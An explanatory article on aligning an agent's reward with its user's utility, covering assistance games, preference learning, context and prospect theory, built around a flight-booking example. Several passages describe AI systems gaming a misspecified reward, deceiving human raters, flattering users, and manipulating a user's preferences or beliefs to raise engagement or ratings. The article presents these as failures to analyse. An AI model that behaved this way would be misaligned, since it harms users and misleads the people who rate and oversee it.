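# Fitting an agent's reward function to its user's utility, and when to accept actions that look sub-optimal

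## The problem: what the agent maximises and what the user values

An autonomous agent is a computer program, or a robot that runs one, that selects its own actions to pursue an objective. Examples include travel-booking assistants, household robots and the systems that choose what people see on a social media site. Designers usually specify an objective and leave an optimisation algorithm to find behaviour that scores well, rather than writing out the behaviour step by step. The objective is usually a function that gives each outcome a number. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) likens the algorithm to a compiler because it turns a short statement of a goal into behaviour that would be too difficult to program by hand, such as steering a robot through a cluttered room. However, the agent pursues the objective as written, which is often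 an incomplete account of what the user wants.

A vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites this textbook example of a reward function that seems reasonable but is incorrect. The paper also contrasts the designer's problem with the one economists study between an employer and an employee. Employees have desires of their own, and the employer has to design incentives around them. With an artificial agent, the mismatch between reward and values comes entirely from missing information, because a designer who could write down the correct reward function could install it.

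In a game, the score can serve as the agent's reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that tasks such as ordering food or answering emails have no such score, and that users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want. They propose learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then optimising it. This assumes that a machine can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

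Researchers often call this problem "value alignment", a term with no settled meaning. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes absent. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, who wrote the review, trace one definition, coordinating objective functions, to the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but prefer a broader one that includes conflicts between groups. The narrower definition leaves out a lot, but it lets a designer calculate how much utility a particular user loses when the agent's objective is wrong.

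### The vocabulary

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes everything about the world at one moment that matters for what happens next and for how good things are. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to each possible next state with some probability. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time, where a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the rewards that come later. The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards:

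Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

The *specified reward* is the reward function that the designer wrote down and gave to the agent. The *user's utility* is the ranking of outcomes, with strengths, that the agent ought to serve. The strengths matter because a bare ranking does not settle trade-offs: from the fact that a user prefers one flight to another, nobody can work out whether the preference would survive a price rise of 20 euros. Nobody observes the user's utility directly either. The agent can at most hold an *estimated utility*, its current best guess. Whichever objective the agent holds at the moment, the action that scores highest by it is the *apparent optimum*. (Papers in this field often use "reward" for all of these, so "the human's reward function" in them usually means the user's utility.)

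*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inferring the reward function requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to their aims, such as noisy rationality, on which people choose better options more often than worse ones. Hadfield-Menell notes that enough data will reveal how the environment works, but no amount will reveal a goal unless the designer first makes such an assumption.

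### Two flights

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, and two are available. The agent's designer has guessed that an hour of travel is as bad as spending 10 euros, but this user would pay 30 euros to save an hour.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Specified reward (minus price, minus 10 per hour) | User's utility (minus price, minus 30 per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 euros | 6 hours | −160 | −280 |
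| B | 160 euros | 3 hours | −190 | −250 |

Flight B costs 60 euros more than flight A and saves three hours, so B is the better choice if the user values an hour at more than 20 euros. The designer's guess is below 20 euros and the user's real figure is above it. As a result, A appears better by 30 euros, when the user is actually better off with B by 30 euros. A guess of 21 euros would also have been wrong, but the agent would still have chosen B.

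The agent has calculated correctly here, and a better optimiser would not help and could easily do harm. Suppose the agent searches more widely and finds flight C, which costs 80 euros and takes seven and a half hours. Flight C has a specified reward of −155, so the agent now chooses it over A, and the user's utility falls from −280 to −305. Hadfield-Menell uses the term "overoptimisation" for outcomes that score well on the stated objective and badly on the true one.

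In symbols, let θ stand for whatever the agent does not know about the user's utility (here, the worth of an hour), and let Q(s, a; θ) be the action value that the user's utility gives to action a in state s. The aim is to choose

a* = the action that maximises Q(s, a; θ) at the true θ.

An agent that holds only a specified reward chooses the action â that maximises a different Q, and the user's loss is Q(s, a*; θ) − Q(s, â; θ), which for flights A and B is −250 − (−280) = 30. An agent that has gathered some evidence can do better. It can weight each candidate θ by its probability given the evidence and maximise the average:

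Σ P(θ | evidence) × Q(s, a; θ), summed over the candidates for θ.

The loss does not disappear, because the average may still lead the agent to choose the wrong flight. But the agent now has a quantity it can improve by gathering information.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies a booking agent of roughly this design. In its flight-booking game, each flight has eight features, such as carrier and price, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. The assistant cannot see the weights. In each round after the first, it can book one of three flights or ask the user for another description. A wrong booking loses points, and a right one earns more if the assistant did not ask for help. Pairs of paid online workers played 813 games and produced 2,568 messages, ranging from "anything but american" to requests for a flight at one exact price.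 Even users who tried to state all their preferences left the trade-offs between features ambiguous. This suggests that a designer can't count on a user to simply report the figure of 30 euros an hour.

### The assistance game

The user also acts while the agent is learning about them: choosing, correcting, explaining, and sometimes waiting to see what the agent does. The flight calculation leaves this out because it treats the user as a fixed fact to find out about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put both parties into one model, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Most later work calls it an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, which may be any software agent. The game begins with an initial state and a value of θ, drawn from a prior distribution that both players know. Only the human observes θ. At every step, both players see the current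 state, both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, R(s, human's action, robot's action; θ). The world then moves to its next state and the process repeats.

The robot and the human share the same payoff, the human's actual reward, so the robot does better whenever it acts on a more accurate estimate of θ, and the designer need not add a separate bonus for learning or asking questions. In the flight example, suppose the agent gives equal odds to the user valuing an hour at 10 euros or 30 euros. Flights A and B then both have an expected utility of −220, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it could learn the true figure first, it would book A for the 10-euro user, who gets −160, and B for the 30-euro user, who gets −250, for an average of −205. The information is therefore worth 15 euros, and a question is worth asking if the time and annoyance of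 answering it matter less to the user than that amount.

The calculation is simpler once the agent has nothing more to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a two-phase version in which the robot first learns and later acts alone, and they prove that in the later phase it should maximise reward for the mean value of θ under its current probabilities. For the flights, that means comparing the average worth of an hour with 20 euros and ignoring the spread. The spread matters while the agent can still ask the user, because it makes the question worth 15 euros.

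"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) gives two reasons not to have a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it as its own. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may infer a desire for coffee and end up wanting coffee itself, when its objective should be for the human to get some. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if no robot were present, but doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it.

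"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes the human is maximising immediate reward, infers only that θ is below a half. It acts on the mean, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. Had the human made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have lost 0.02 on their own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's. Counting both sets of items, the mixed choice is worth 51 and the staples-only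 choice 92 × (1 − θ), so the human should mix whenever θ is at least 41/92 and, by symmetry, at most 51/92, whereas an expert acting alone would mix only when θ is exactly one half.

Users who understand how the agent learns therefore have a reason to act in ways that look slightly wrong. The same paper simulated a grid-navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Demonstrations chosen to be instructive left the robot with lower regret (the gap between the reward available and the reward collected) than demonstrations that simply maximised reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task where the simulated human sometimes waits, which achieves nothing in itself, because picking an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot about the recipe. The humans in both papers are simulated. The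 theory implies that real users would gain by teaching this carefully, but whether they do so is an empirical question.

A second motivation for the game comes from problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to train most current AI assistants. People rate a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to give responses that get high ratings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this can reward deception, because raters can be fooled, and that it gives the assistant little reason to ask clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the user's real utility rather than the rating, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the user. This is true of the game as defined, but an actual system still has to learn about θ from what people say or do, and this evidence can mislead it.

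Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies for such a game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. They also showed that the robot needs to track only the current state and the probabilities it assigns to values of θ. This makes the problem far easier than the general one of coordinating two players with private information, but it is still hard to solve. The reduction also assumes that the human and robot could agree on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

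For years the worked examples had around ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues moved to a version of the building game Minecraft where the human knows which house to build, the assistant does not, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, apparently because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. Their method, which predicts the human's next actions and plans with those predictions, cut the number of blocks a simulated human had to place or break from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. In a study with real players, the assistant also reduced the number of actions people took, and the players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is good evidence that the computation can scale, but weaker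 evidence that an assistant can find out what people value, since the goal in every episode is a definite arrangement of blocks that the player can see.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent theoretical work, studies a game that repeats over T rounds, with a preference that may change from round to round. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms for both players that provably come close to a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of policies in hindsight would have achieved. The shortfall from that fraction grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in general unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most theorists doubt. These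 are worst-case results, and a flight-booking agent may face much easier games. But the assistant in this model sees the reward after every round, which a booking agent seldom does.

Another assumption is that the human knows θ. A traveller who has never taken a night flight may not know how bad one is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they like by trying things. In its simulations, an agent with the correct model of how the person learns improved the results for most kinds of learner. An agent that assumed the person was already near-optimal could leave them worse off than having no help, because such an agent treats the person's experiments as preferences.

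### What "sub-optimal" can mean

People who say that an agent should sometimes take a sub-optimal action may have any of three quite different situations in mind.

(1) The action is worse by the specified reward but better by the user's utility, as when the agent books B for the 30-euro user. Here the specified reward is wrong, and evidence about the user justifies the action, such as past bookings, a remark about a tight schedule, or an answer to a direct question. The agent should use that evidence to revise its estimate of what an hour is worth to the user, which will make B appear optimal by the reward as well.

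(2) The user has chosen something that the agent's estimate ranks lower. Suppose the agent has watched a dozen holiday bookings and settled on 10 euros an hour, and the user now orders B. By that estimate, the order is a mistake that costs 30. The user may know something the agent does not, such as a meeting that afternoon, or may have misread the arrival time. Hadfield-Menell gives an example of an agent misjudging this badly, a coffee-making robot whose owner usually orders high-calorie drinks but sometimes picks a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot's model does not include a calorie budget, so it comes to treat the light orders as mistakes and makes only the high-calorie drinks. But the owner does sometimes choose badly before the first cup of the day, and a robot that always followed orders could not correct those mistakes.

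In a case like this, the agent has to judge whether the user's particular choice is better informed than its own estimate, and more evidence about utility in general does not settle that. If the agent thinks there is a probability p that an hour is worth 30 euros to the user today, and otherwise 10, following the order gains 60p − 30 euros on average, which is positive when p is above one half. The order itself should raise p by an amount that depends on how often this user makes mistakes. The question of obedience is how far an agent should carry out orders it would not have chosen.

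(3) Even if the agent's estimate is perfectly good and the user has ordered nothing in particular, the agent has reason to take a plan with a higher cost in its own model when the user expects that plan or has to carry it out. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) defines an explicable plan as one that the robot can execute to reach the goal, though perhaps not at the lowest cost, and whose cost in the human's model of the robot is close to the lowest that this model allows. Departing from expectations causes problems even when the agent is right. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a toddler who puzzles onlookers by playing the best move at chess.

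The flights also show the other case, where the user must do the work. Suppose connection D costs 90 euros and takes four hours, and the user has to collect a bag and check it in again at a second desk. For the 30-euro user it scores −210, comfortably ahead of B, if all goes well. If the user would miss the second flight one time in four and then have to spend another 200 euros, the expected score drops to −260 and B is the better booking. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) analyses recommendations that people follow only some of the time. It finds that the best plan is still the best advice when the person follows either all of it or none of it, but may not be when people follow some steps and skip others.

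A costlier plan of this kind is not sub-optimal under a complete utility function, which would include the user's dislike of being surprised and the risk of a missed connection. But the agent can't learn these from a better estimate of what an hour is worth to the user. It needs a model of what the user expects it to do, or of which steps the user will actually complete.

The justifications are therefore not interchangeable, and a designer who confuses them can teach the agent something false. Flight B costs 70 euros more than D and saves one hour. The agent might book B because the user would probably miss the connection on D. If the next version of the agent learns from the booking record as though the user had freely preferred B, it will infer that this user values an hour at well over 30 euros.

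## Deciding what counts as the user's utility and modelling what shapes it

A designer has to decide what the user's utility consists of before estimating it, because the same booking or remark can be good evidence of one kind of utility and poor evidence of another. The agent could serve the preferences that the user's choices imply, which economists call *revealed preferences*, or the user's *stated preferences*, which are what they say they want. It could also serve the preferences the user would have *on reflection*, if they had the facts and time to think, or the user's *welfare*, which is how well their life goes, whether or not they would have asked for that.

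For many trips, the same flight is best under all four targets. They differ for a traveller who always books the cheapest ticket but says price hardly matters to her. She would pay for a shorter flight if she added up the working hours she loses, and she sleeps badly for two nights after any long journey. An agent that learns only from her bookings will keep buying cheap tickets, and each new booking will make it more confident that she wants them.

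### Where choices and utility come apart

Recommender systems, which select the posts or videos a person sees next, usually learn from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this can fail even when a platform's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have assumed the guest wanted more and refilled it.

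Their model divides the user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a forward-looking self, "system 2". After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on automatically. System 2 can leave only when system 1 has no such urge. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. A session therefore has a first part that system 2 values and a second part in which system 2 would rather leave but system 1 keeps going. Adding the two parts gives:

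expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the platform at all, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the formulas give these figures:

| p (pull of "one more item") | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
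| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform sees only session lengths, so every rise in p looks like an improvement until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that makes sessions longest gives the user exactly zero utility. Sessions also get longer when q rises, which is good for the user, and the platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether p or q has changed. A larger p can also be good for the user. If the more tempting content is also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, utility climbs to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero at p = 0.95, where sessions are longest.

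The paper's argument is theoretical and uses no data on users. Experiments it cites found that people induced to stay off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. This is consistent with the model but doesn't test it. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Someone who regards an evening of silly videos as well-earned rest might reject that assumption for some sessions.

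If engagement is a poor measure, a platform can look for a signal closer to what it wants to measure. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter with data from millions of users. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each recommended tweet, and their objective is the probability that the user values the tweet, given everything the user did with it. To connect value to behaviour, they need an "anchor", an action whose meaning they are willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that a user who presses it does not value the tweet.

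The method makes three further assumptions. Whether people press the button must depend on whether they value the tweet, whatever else they have done with it. Pressing the button must not cause any of the other actions. Once a user has pressed it, the actions that led to the press must add no information about value. Milli and colleagues also need to know how often people take those earlier actions on tweets they value and on tweets they don't. They estimate this by comparing random recommendations with algorithmic ones, assuming that the algorithm finds more tweets that people value. They warn that this estimate is rough, because an algorithm tuned to attract clicks will also get more of them for reasons other than value. The resulting model ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger than a click, though nobody set those weights by hand.

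The choice of anchor largely determines what "value" means in such a model. People press "See less often" when something annoys them, but someone absorbed in videos that they will regret tomorrow probably does not press it. This anchor may therefore be better at detecting irritating content than absorbing content that people later regret.

Asking users directly has its own problems, because people leave trade-offs unclear, as the players of Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game did, and contradict their earlier statements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. Both requests are clear, but to choose between them, the assistant needs a view about what Alice would want on reflection,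 or about what is good for her.

For a booking agent, the best target is probably what the user would prefer on reflection. The user's choices and statements are imperfect evidence of this. An agent that targeted welfare instead would overrule the user whenever their wishes conflicted with the designer's measure of welfare, while one that targeted revealed preferences would treat every tired late-night purchase as a considered view. However, nobody observes preferences on reflection, so the agent must make assumptions about when behaviour departs from them.

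### Whether preferences are the right foundation

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong place to start. They challenge the four claims that make up what they call the "preferentist" approach: people roughly maximise a utility function; rational agents maximise expected utility; an agent aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences; and an agent aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences. The first and third matter most for an agent with a single user.

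Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a utility number records the result but not the reasons. Suppose a traveller avoids an airline because it treats its staff badly. An agent that has learned only a penalty for that airline cannot tell that the penalty should disappear when the airline signs a fair contract with them. A utility function also requires that the user can compare any two options on one scale, but people may hold values that they cannot trade off in this way. Preferences also change and conflict between contexts, so telling an agent to satisfy them does not give it a single target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an agent with standards that suit its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

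The best reply concedes much of this and defends preferences as an input. The ideal of a good travel assistant does not determine which flight to book. A good assistant books the flight that suits this traveller, so it must estimate how the traveller weighs money against time. The role standard limits how the assistant gets and uses that estimate, for example by forbidding it to exploit the traveller's bad moods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for this, because they object to reward learning only beyond narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Weighing price against travel time is a very good example of such a task. The reply is much weaker for an assistant that advises on whether to move abroad or care for a parent.

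Incomplete preferences can arise even in the narrow case. Suppose the traveller values an hour at somewhere between 15 and 25 euros and has no more exact figure in mind. Flights A and B break even at 20 euros an hour, so the traveller's preferences don't determine which is better. An agent that takes the midpoint would conclude that the traveller is indifferent. It would do better to show both flights, because the traveller has no exact figure to give if asked. If the traveller did have a figure and the agent just didn't know whether it was 10 or 30 euros, the agent could find out by asking.

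The complaint that utility functions ignore change and context is easier to meet, because a utility function can include both.

### Utility as a function of outcome and user state

We can write the user's utility as R(s, a; u), where s is the state of the world, a is the agent's action and u is the *user state*, meaning anything about the user or their situation that affects how much they value an outcome. The agent may know u, for example by reading a calendar, or may have to infer it along with everything else it does not know about the user.

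For each influence on utility, the designer must choose whether the agent should respect it or correct for it. An agent that respects an influence takes the action that maximises R(s, a; u) at the user's present state. An agent that corrects for it still uses the present state to explain what the user did, but judges outcomes at a reference state u*, such as the user's state when rested and well informed. For example, a traveller queueing after a cancelled flight might pay 90 euros to save an hour. An agent that respects the traveller's frustration will pay the same price the next time this happens, while one that corrects for it will still value the traveller's time at 30 euros an hour and attribute the other 60 euros to the queue.

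Both agents may have learned exactly the same function R, so data about behaviour will not settle which is right. The designer has to judge whether the user would, on reflection, want the agent to act on that state. (False beliefs and planning errors also distort choices, but correcting for those takes an explicit model of how the user reasons.)

### Context

Suppose an hour is worth 30 euros to the user on workdays and 10 on holidays, and the user's trips are split evenly between the two. An agent that assumes a single value will estimate about 20. Suppose also that a third flight, E, costs 125 euros and takes four and a half hours.

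| Flight | Workday (30 per hour) | Holiday (10 per hour) | Averaged figure (20 per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 euros, 6 hours | −280 | −160 | −220 |
| B: 160 euros, 3 hours | −250 | −190 | −220 |
| E: 125 euros, 4.5 hours | −260 | −170 | −215 |

The averaging agent always books E, which is never the best flight on either kind of day, so the user loses 10 euros on each trip. If E is full, A and B tie. Whichever one the agent then books regularly, the user loses 30 euros on half of all trips, or 15 on average. More bookings do not help, because they only make the agent more certain of the average. If the user keeps switching to B on workdays and to A on holidays, an agent with a single figure can explain this only as carelessness, and it may come to trust the user's orders less.

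The agent can tell workdays from holidays by looking at the calendar. If it couldn't, the average would be the right figure to use. Almost any user would also want the agent to respect the influence of workdays and holidays.

Learning a separate utility function for every context would take a lot of data. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, observe that context often changes how much a feature matters while the underlying preference stays the same. A robot arm can pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one, though the user cares about safety equally in both cases. For each feature φ, their method learns a *calibrated feature* φ′(φ(s), s), which takes the raw feature and the whole state and returns an adjusted value. The reward is a function of these adjusted values, which in their experiments is a weighted sum.

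In the flight example, the agent could keep a fixed weight of 30 euros an hour and learn that an hour on holiday counts as a third of an hour. Flight A's six hours become two, and its score is −100 − 30 × 2 = −160, as in the table. The agent could then reuse the adjustment for train journeys, or for another user who weights time differently but whose holidays have the same effect.

To teach a calibrated feature, the user compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects that single feature, or that there is no difference. In simulated tabletop tasks, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method matched the reward accuracy of other methods with a tenth as many preference queries, and did up to 15% better when only 5 to 10 queries were available. The advantage was smaller when context affected all the features rather than one. The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of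 calibrated features, which favours the method.

Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how to carry utensils of varying sharpness. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the raw ones, with little further gain between 50 and 100 queries. Six of them shared a general pattern for how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six had five different variations on it. A designer can therefore start from a common pattern but will probably have to adjust it for many users. The method also needs features that people can understand. In simulation, it sometimes failed to learn that a feature no longer mattered at all, such as distance from a stove that was off.

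### A state the agent cannot see

An agent can check a calendar to see whether today is a workday, but it has to infer from the user's reactions whether the user is in a hurry. Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025), in *Latent Preference Bandits*, study this as a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how good only that option was. They assume that a hidden state determines the order in which a person ranks the options, but not the scores the person would give them. For example, two patients with the same disease subtype may do best on the same treatments but rate their symptoms differently because one tolerates pain better.

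An agent that expects all users to score on the same scale can misread a harsh marker. Suppose hurried users rank three flights B, E, A, and relaxed users rank them A, E, B. The agent expects every user to give 5 to their favourite, 4 to the next and 3 to the last, but a hurried user who marks harshly gives 3, 2 and 1. When the agent books B and receives a 3, it concludes that the user is relaxed, because it expects a relaxed user to give B a 3. An agent that knows only the two possible orders draws no conclusion from a single 3. If E then receives a 2, this agent considers the user more likely to be hurried, because hurried users prefer B to E.

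The algorithm of Mwai and colleagues keeps a probability for each possible state. In every round it draws a state at random from these probabilities and takes the best option for that state. After receiving the rating, it finds for each state the average ratings that best fit the record so far while keeping to that state's order, and it raises the probability of the states that fit well. In simulations with ten options and five states, the algorithm did about as well as a method given the exact average ratings in advance, although that method settled sooner. When people in the same state used different scales, the algorithm did better than that method. Results were similar with simulated users built from real film ratings.

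Here the designer respects the effect of being in a hurry, because it changes what a flight is worth to the user, but corrects for the effect of being a harsh marker, which doesn't. A preference order without strengths can identify the best of three flights, but it can't show whether asking a question is worth a minute of the user's time. The method also needs a list of the possible orders, and it assumes that each user's hidden state never changes.

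When the user's state changes, the agent has to give old evidence less weight. Suppose it was 90% sure yesterday that the user was in a hurry, and that the user's mood, hurried or relaxed, stays the same from one day to the next 80% of the time. Before seeing new evidence, it should be 74% sure that the user is in a hurry today (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the user then rejects a slow flight, which hurried users do 70% of the time and relaxed users 20%, its confidence rises to 91%.

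### Gains, losses and small probabilities

People often react to a risky option differently from how its average outcome would suggest. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes these reactions. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, used it as an agent's objective. The value of an uncertain outcome Y is

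V(Y) = ∫ w⁺(P(u⁺(Y) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(u⁻(Y) > z)) dz, with both integrals running from 0 to infinity.

The first integral covers gains and the second covers losses. The functions u⁺ and u⁻ bend the amounts, and w⁺ and w⁻ bend the probabilities. Without any bending, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. In their experiments, Ramasubramanian and colleagues set both u⁺(x) and u⁻(x) to |x|^0.88, so that doubling an amount less than doubles its effect, and used

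w(κ) = κ^η / (κ^η + (1 − κ)^η)^(1/η), with η = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Probability weighting raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Connection D scores −210 for the 30-euro user, and loses another 200 if the user misses the second flight. If that happens 15% of the time, D has an expected score of −240 and beats B at −250. The weighting for losses turns 15% into about 22%. If we apply that weight to the 200 euros without also transforming the amount, D's score falls to −253 and B wins. The right booking depends on why the user gives the risk so much weight. If the user would spend the whole journey worrying about the connection, the agent should take that distress into account and book B. If the user only overestimates the chance of missing the flight, the agent should give them the correct figure and recommend D.

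The details of the functions need checking against real choices. Ramasubramanian and colleagues introduce the theory with a choice between a certain $500 and a 10% chance of $5,000. They write that people tend to take the certain gain but tend to gamble when both amounts are losses. Their own functions predict the reverse. The certain gain has a value of about 237 and the gamble about 335, because the functions give a 10% chance a weight of nearly 19%. For losses, the gamble has a value of −306 and the certain loss −237.

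Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained agents to cross two grids with obstacles, using two algorithms based on prospect theory and, for comparison, Q-learning, a standard method that minimises expected cost. In the larger grid, the Q-learning agent entered the lowest-cost obstacle 29.82 times per run on average, while the other two agents entered it 0.01 and 1.87 times. No agent entered the highest-cost obstacle. In the smaller grid, avoiding the obstacle sometimes raised the total cost. They conclude that the new agents behave more like a human user, who might also take a longer route to avoid an obstacle.

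No human took part, so the resemblance is a conjecture. Every cost in both grids is positive, so all the outcomes fall on the same side of the reference point and the experiments never test the difference between gains and losses. The objective also gives losses no more weight than equal gains. In the larger grid, the Q-learning agent mostly incurred higher costs than the others, which is odd for a method that minimises expected cost and may mean that it had not finished learning. On this evidence, it is safer to use prospect theory to explain users' choices than to use it as the objective.

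### The agent's own effect on the user

A reference point is often just what the user expected, and an agent can change those expectations. An agent that forecasts a five-hour journey and then books a three-hour one will please the user without having improved the trip. The same problem arises for every part of u that the agent's actions can affect.

Carroll and colleagues model this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. Unlike in an ordinary decision process, each action can change the user state as well as the world, so the transition probabilities are T(s′, u′ | s, u, a), and each user state has its own reward function. These reward functions may assign different rewards to the same action, and the agent's behaviour affects which of them will apply.

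In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob as he is now rates this at −100, but it would turn him into a believer, who rates each further dose at +100. The total is zero after the second dose and positive from the third, so an agent that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Present-day Bob wants the agent never to show him the theories and the believer wants it always to show them, so no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics cannot settle which Bob to trust, because the same numbers can describe a different story in which the influence seems welcome.

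The flight agent has a similar incentive. Between A and B, a user who values an hour at 30 euros can get at most −250, while one who values it at 10 euros can get −160. The agent gains 90 points per trip if it can turn the first user into the second, perhaps by showing them articles that praise slow travel. A point probably doesn't mean the same to the user before and after the change, but an agent that adds up ratings over time counts them equally.

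Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a cost in each.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's self at each moment | The agent gains by making the user easier to please |
| Final | The last self, for the whole history | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Initial | The first self, for the whole future | The user's early views become locked in, and later selves may be miserable |
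| Natural shifts | The selves the user would have had without the agent | The agent cannot help the user's judgement to improve beyond these, and some harmful influence remains |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment, but the agent must not alter how the user changes | Often the agent may do nothing useful |
| Myopic | The present self, one step ahead | The agent ignores delayed harm and loses capability |
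| Privileged | One self that the designer considers correct | The designer must justify the choice, and serving that self can still change the user into another |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the user could become must find the agent at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

An agent following the initial rule can push a user into a life he will hate, even though it ignores later selves and so seems to have no reason to create them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his first self pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he rates every day at −10. The flight agent would make a milder version of this mistake if it kept booking B for a user who had retired and no longer minded long journeys.

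Unambiguous desirability is the only one of the eight that guarantees no self ends up worse off than without the agent. Suppose the user would book A if left alone, and could come to value an hour at either 10 or 30 euros. The agent may not book B or E, because the 10-euro self would be 30 euros worse off with B and 10 euros worse off with E. It may book only a flight that both selves find at least as good as A, such as one that is cheaper and no slower.

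Changing how far ahead the agent plans does not remove the problem either. A short horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it makes clickbait more attractive, because clickbait gets attention immediately and loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement resemble the real-time rule. Standard training of chatbots on human ratings resembles the final rule, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people. These comparisons depend on simplifications, and the examples are small and show only that a failure is possible, not how common it is. The model also cannot directly express a wish about influence itself, such as "persuade me with arguments but not with flattery".

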